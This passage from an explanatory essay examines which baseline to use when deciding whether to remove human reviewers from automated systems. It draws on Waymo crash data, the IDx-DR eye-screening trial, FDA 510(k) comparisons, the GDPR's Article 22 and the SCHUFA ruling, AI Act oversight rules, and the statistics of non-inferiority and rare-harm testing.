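|---|---|
| Technicians alone | 80 |
| Technicians checking the software's labels | 92 |
| Software alone | 90 |
| Fixed target | 85 |

The clinic already uses the software and the technicians together, so if it drops the technicians, it will find two fewer patients in every 100. Only a comparison with the present arrangement shows that loss, because the software alone does better than the technicians alone and passes the target. The supervised baseline, meaning the measured performance of the machine together with the people who now control part of it, is therefore usually the right standard for deciding whether to remove a person from a system already in use.

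CLOSE IT compared insulin pump use with and without meal announcements, keeping the pump and algorithm the same. In the heart-monitor study by Johnson and colleagues, the technicians used an older program than the one that would replace them, so the study did not isolate the effect of removing human supervision.

The comparison can also favour the autonomous system. If reviewers make the results worse, as people often did in experiments where the AI was better than they were, removing them will improve the measured results.

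### Waymo and the human driver

Ordinary people working without the machine are a better baseline than a supervised system when they are the realistic alternative to it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, compares its cars with the human drivers around them. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's safety data page.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
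|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. To make the comparison fairer, Waymo uses human crashes from the same counties and leaves out freeways. It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense parts of a city have more crashes.

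Waymo has to report even minor contacts, while people often don't report a crash to the police. The company therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human rate for serious crashes isn't corrected, so that comparison may understate Waymo's advantage.

The comparison also depends on which drivers are included. The average for all drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, so a car could beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has compared its software with such a driver in other research, but it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive driving because nobody knows how many miles people drive that way.

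Insurance claims data comes closer to a comparison between autonomous cars and drivers assisted by machines. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, many of which can brake or steer to help avoid a crash. Driver assistance therefore explains little of the difference between Waymo's cars and drivers in general.

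None of this shows whether Waymo's cars would be safer still with a trained operator at the wheel. That question hardly matters to a taxi passenger, whose alternative is an ordinary driver, but it mattered much more to Waymo when it was deciding whether to remove its operators.

### Eye screening and the fixed target

A fixed target is useful where nobody currently does the task reliably. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. But fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

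IDx-DR is software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's practice. No doctor reads the photographs. If the software finds more than mild damage, the doctor refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise the patient should come back in a year. In April 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

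The trial enrolled 900 people at ten practices, whose staff had four hours' training with the camera. Experts at a reading centre then judged better photographs of the same eyes. Their judgement was the reference standard, which determined who really had the disease. The baseline that IDx-DR had to meet was a separate pair of numbers:

| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
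| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Share of healthy people correctly cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The trial leaves some doubt about whether the true sensitivity exceeds the 85% target, because the confidence interval extends below it. Only 198 of the people analysed had the disease. If the true sensitivity was 87.2%, the trial would have needed about 890 people with the disease to put the whole interval above the target.

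A comparison with doctors would have been an easier test for the software. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly caught 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same standard.

A fixed target is also only as good as the reasons for choosing it. The FDA's summary of its decision, reproduced by Innolitics, attributes the targets to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". Neither reason is based on how many missed cases a patient should accept. According to Innolitics' *K221183*, a later product for the same task, AEYE-DS, had to exceed 82% sensitivity and correctly clear more than 87% of healthy people, so it could miss slightly more disease than the earlier product but had to raise fewer false alarms.

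### Comparing a device with an older device

Makers of most new medical devices in the United States can use the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an older one, called the predicate, instead of requiring a wholly new standard. Insulet plans to use this route for its insulin pump. To be substantially equivalent to the predicate, the new device must have the same intended use and be at least as safe and effective, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

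IDx-DR had no suitable predicate, so it went through a separate route for new types of device. Its authorisation made it a possible predicate for others, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*. The maker's own version 2.3 was one of the devices that followed. According to Innolitics' *K213037*, the maker ran version 2.3 on images from the original trial and compared it with version 2.0. Version 2.3 detected 87.7% of cases and correctly cleared 90.1% of healthy people.

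The baseline in a 510(k) comparison can be supervised or autonomous, depending on the predicate, the marketed device that the new one is compared with. Once one autonomous eye-screening device is on the market, the maker of the next one can use it as the predicate and doesn't have to show what a human reader would have added.

Repeated comparisons can also let standards slip. If each new version is allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than the last, sensitivity could fall from 87% to 77% after five versions, even though every version passed. Using a fixed minimum alongside the comparison would prevent this. The FDA also required IDx-DR's maker to follow a protocol that specifies which software changes need a new 510(k) application.

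### How European law makes supervision the default

In the European Union, an organisation can't always remove a human reviewer just because the machine performs well without one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

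The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

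The court disagreed. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refused consumers with low scores a loan "in almost all cases". Where a lender draws strongly on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the article applies even if nobody complains.

Scoring and deciding are separate steps in a system's design, but the court looked at how much the decision depended on the score. An organisation may therefore gain little legally by adding a clerk who nearly always follows the score.

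AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, reports that the European Commission wanted to move away from this general ban in its proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A compromise draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appears to have dropped the change, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) by the digital rights group EDRi.

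Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's summary, people must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and override it, and they should know the risk of relying on it too much. Oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Two people must confirm certain biometric identifications, but otherwise a person does not have to approve every decision, and being able to intervene or make corrections may be enough.

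The rule does not apply yet. A separate Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it from August 2026:

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A listed system already on the market before the first date has to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without meeting Article 14, although the GDPR would still apply to its decisions.

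The Act lists AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. The law firm William Fry reads the exception as covering systems whose main intended purpose is fraud detection. A bank could not safely rely on it for a credit model that also catches some fraud. The firm's article, republished by Mondaq, says that anti-money-laundering systems ordinarily fall outside the high-risk list too, unless they are also meant to assess credit.

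The exception applies only under the AI Act. A declined card purchase probably has too small an effect to come under Article 22 of the GDPR, but a blocked bank account might be covered. Even then, according to the GDPR's introduction, national or EU law may authorise fraud monitoring without human involvement, provided there are safeguards.

### Testing what the reviewer adds

The heart clinic can use a non-inferiority test to find out how much it would lose by dropping its technicians. Let S be the share of arrhythmias that the supervised system finds, A the share that the software finds alone, and M the margin, the largest loss that the clinic will accept. The test starts by assuming that the loss is too large:

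S − A ≥ M

The clinic can reject that assumption only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the loss is below M. If it tests the two arrangements on separate groups of patients, the condition is:

(S − A) + 1.96 × √[S(1 − S) ÷ n + A(1 − A) ÷ n] < M

Here n is the number of patients with an arrhythmia in each group. If S is 92%, A is 90% and n is 1,000, the upper end is 4.5 percentage points, so the software passes with a margin of 5 points but fails with a margin of 4.

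With only 250 patients in each group, the interval runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 7, so the trial would be too small to rule out a serious loss. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, and a supplier could easily present that as proof that the technicians add nothing.

The clinic can get a more precise estimate by testing both arrangements on the same recordings. Suppose that in 1,000 recordings with an arrhythmia, the technicians catch 30 arrhythmias that the software missed and wrongly delete 10 that it found. The loss from dropping the technicians is still 2 points, but the upper end of the interval falls to 3.2 because only the 40 recordings on which the results differ add to the uncertainty.

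The margin is the hardest part to choose. The loss measured in this test is the technicians' contribution, so the margin is the largest contribution the clinic is willing to give up. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the clinic accepts up to 50 more missed patients for every 1,000 with an arrhythmia. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much a missed arrhythmia harms the patient and on what else the clinic could do with the technicians' time.

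In drug trials, regulators generally want a margin smaller than the existing drug's advantage over a placebo, so that a useless new drug can't pass. The same rule would keep the clinic's margin below 12 points, because technicians with software find 12 points more than technicians alone. With a margin of 12, software could pass even if it were no better than technicians working without it. The clinic should choose a much smaller margin and set it before seeing any results.

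Small margins are expensive, however. If the software really is as good alone, at 92%, the number of patients that each group needs for an 80% chance of passing is about:

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ M²

| Margin | Patients with an arrhythmia in each group | Extra missed patients allowed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 460 | 50 |
| 2 points | 2,900 | 20 |
| 1 point | 11,500 | 10 |

This gives anyone who pays for a trial a reason to prefer a generous margin. The clinic also needs a limit on false alarms, because software that flagged every patient would never miss a case.

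### Harms too rare to appear in a trial

A machine can perform well on average and still occasionally make a disastrous mistake. An organisation needs far more cases to rule out such mistakes than to measure ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a machine causes a serious harm with probability p in each case. The chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

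(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 300 cases without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an organisation needs about 30,000 cases without harm, which would take 30 years at a clinic that monitors 1,000 patients a year. If harm occurs in one case, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases.

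A clean record can mislead, as Waymo's results for individual cities show. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three cities, and it reports this on its page as a 100% reduction in each.

| City | Million miles | Upper bound (3 ÷ miles) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the cars are clearly safer by this measure. In Austin the bound is just below the human rate, and Waymo's two-sided interval would put the bound at about 0.18, slightly above that rate. In Atlanta the serious-crash record alone can't rule out that the cars are worse than people, but their much lower rate of injury crashes makes that unlikely.

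The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. A software update can change the machine's behaviour, so cases from before the update are weaker evidence. Cases are not always independent either. The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers at once, and a long record of uneventful updates could not have shown how many computers a faulty one would crash.

### When the reviewers are poor

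A supervised system is a weak baseline if the supervision is weak. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who are supposed to make the final decision may come to "rubber-stamp" what the AI suggests. If the clinic's technicians approved every label without reading it, the supervised system and the software alone would find the same arrhythmias. The software would then pass a non-inferiority test even if it found only 40% of the arrhythmias present.

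The test would still correctly show that these technicians add nothing, but that doesn't mean the software is safe. The clinic therefore also needs a fixed minimum standard, and should find out whether technicians with enough time would do better.

An employer that wants to automate a job also has an incentive to give reviewers too many cases, because this lowers the baseline and makes it easier to show that the machine does just as well without them. To prevent this, whoever approves the test should set the staffing and the time per case beforehand.

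### Finding out what the machine would have done

A supervised system's records include the effects of human intervention, which can make the machine look better than it is. For example, when an operator brakes in time, the statistics omit the crash that the software might have caused.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) tried to recover these events in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. They examined 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in and around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and 2020. Whenever an operator took over, they simulated what the car would have done otherwise. They started each simulation from the car's position, speed and sensor readings at that moment, and used the software version the car was running. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user, they used a second model to estimate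 whether that person would have braked or swerved in time.

The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, some of them trivial. The simulations added 29 that the operators had probably prevented. An airbag would have inflated in the eight most serious events. Five of these were simulated, so a count of only actual contacts would have missed them.

More than 99.9% of the takeovers would not have led to any contact, so counting every takeover as a failure would have been just as misleading. The simulated outcomes are estimates, because Waymo designed the model of how other people react, and that model produced only one reaction to each situation.

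Software that only makes recommendations is easier to test because it can run silently on live cases. Dutta and colleagues ran Epic's sepsis score this way, hiding it from clinicians. At the clinic, a silent trial would show which recordings the software would have cleared, and technicians who had not seen its labels could read the same recordings.

A silent trial can't show the effects of the machine's actions. If a fraud model marks a payment to be refused during the trial, the bank never learns how the customer would have reacted to the refusal. The trial also can't show how criminals would adapt, because the system isn't stopping them yet.

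The next step is to remove human review gradually. Waymo starts in a new area with people driving the cars, then lets the software drive with a trained operator on board, and removes the operator only when it judges the car ready, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). By September 2020, only 74,000 of its more than 20 million self-driving miles had been driverless.

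The clinic could begin with recordings that the software rates as almost certainly normal. It could let the software clear a random 5% of these without a technician, and have technicians read them a few days later. If the technicians find too many missed arrhythmias, the clinic goes back to checking every recording. Otherwise, it can raise the share. It should do so slowly because, by the 3 ÷ n rule, 300 cleared recordings without a dangerous miss rule out only a dangerous-miss rate above 1%.

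The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, as published on EUR-Lex, makes such tests easier. It extends the AI Act's provisions on real-world testing to high-risk AI in regulated products, subject to safeguards.

### Who answers for the decision

An autonomous system can match a supervised system's accuracy and still leave people worse off if nobody is responsible for its mistakes. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation usually assumes the people responsible for an activity also control it and can foresee its risks. That assumption may fail when an AI system decides and acts by itself. The knowledge needed to prevent a mistake may also be divided among the companies that build, adapt and use the model.

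One way to make a system autonomous is to agree on who is responsible for errors before removing the human reviewer. The maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the system's results in place of the clinicians, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This gives the maker a financial reason to prevent errors. It also seems fairer than blaming a doctor who never read the retinal photographs, though compensation can't restore a patient's sight.

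People also need a way to challenge a decision. Where the GDPR allows an automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A lender can meet this requirement without having someone approve every loan if the staff who hear challenges can change the outcome. A trial of the autonomous system could record how many people challenge its decisions, how long they wait and how often they succeed.

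Those figures would be of little use if applicants couldn't find out what to challenge. OQ believed some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which facts it had used or how much each had counted, because it considered them trade secrets. The CJEU noted that a lender generally could not have told her either, because it does not have that information.
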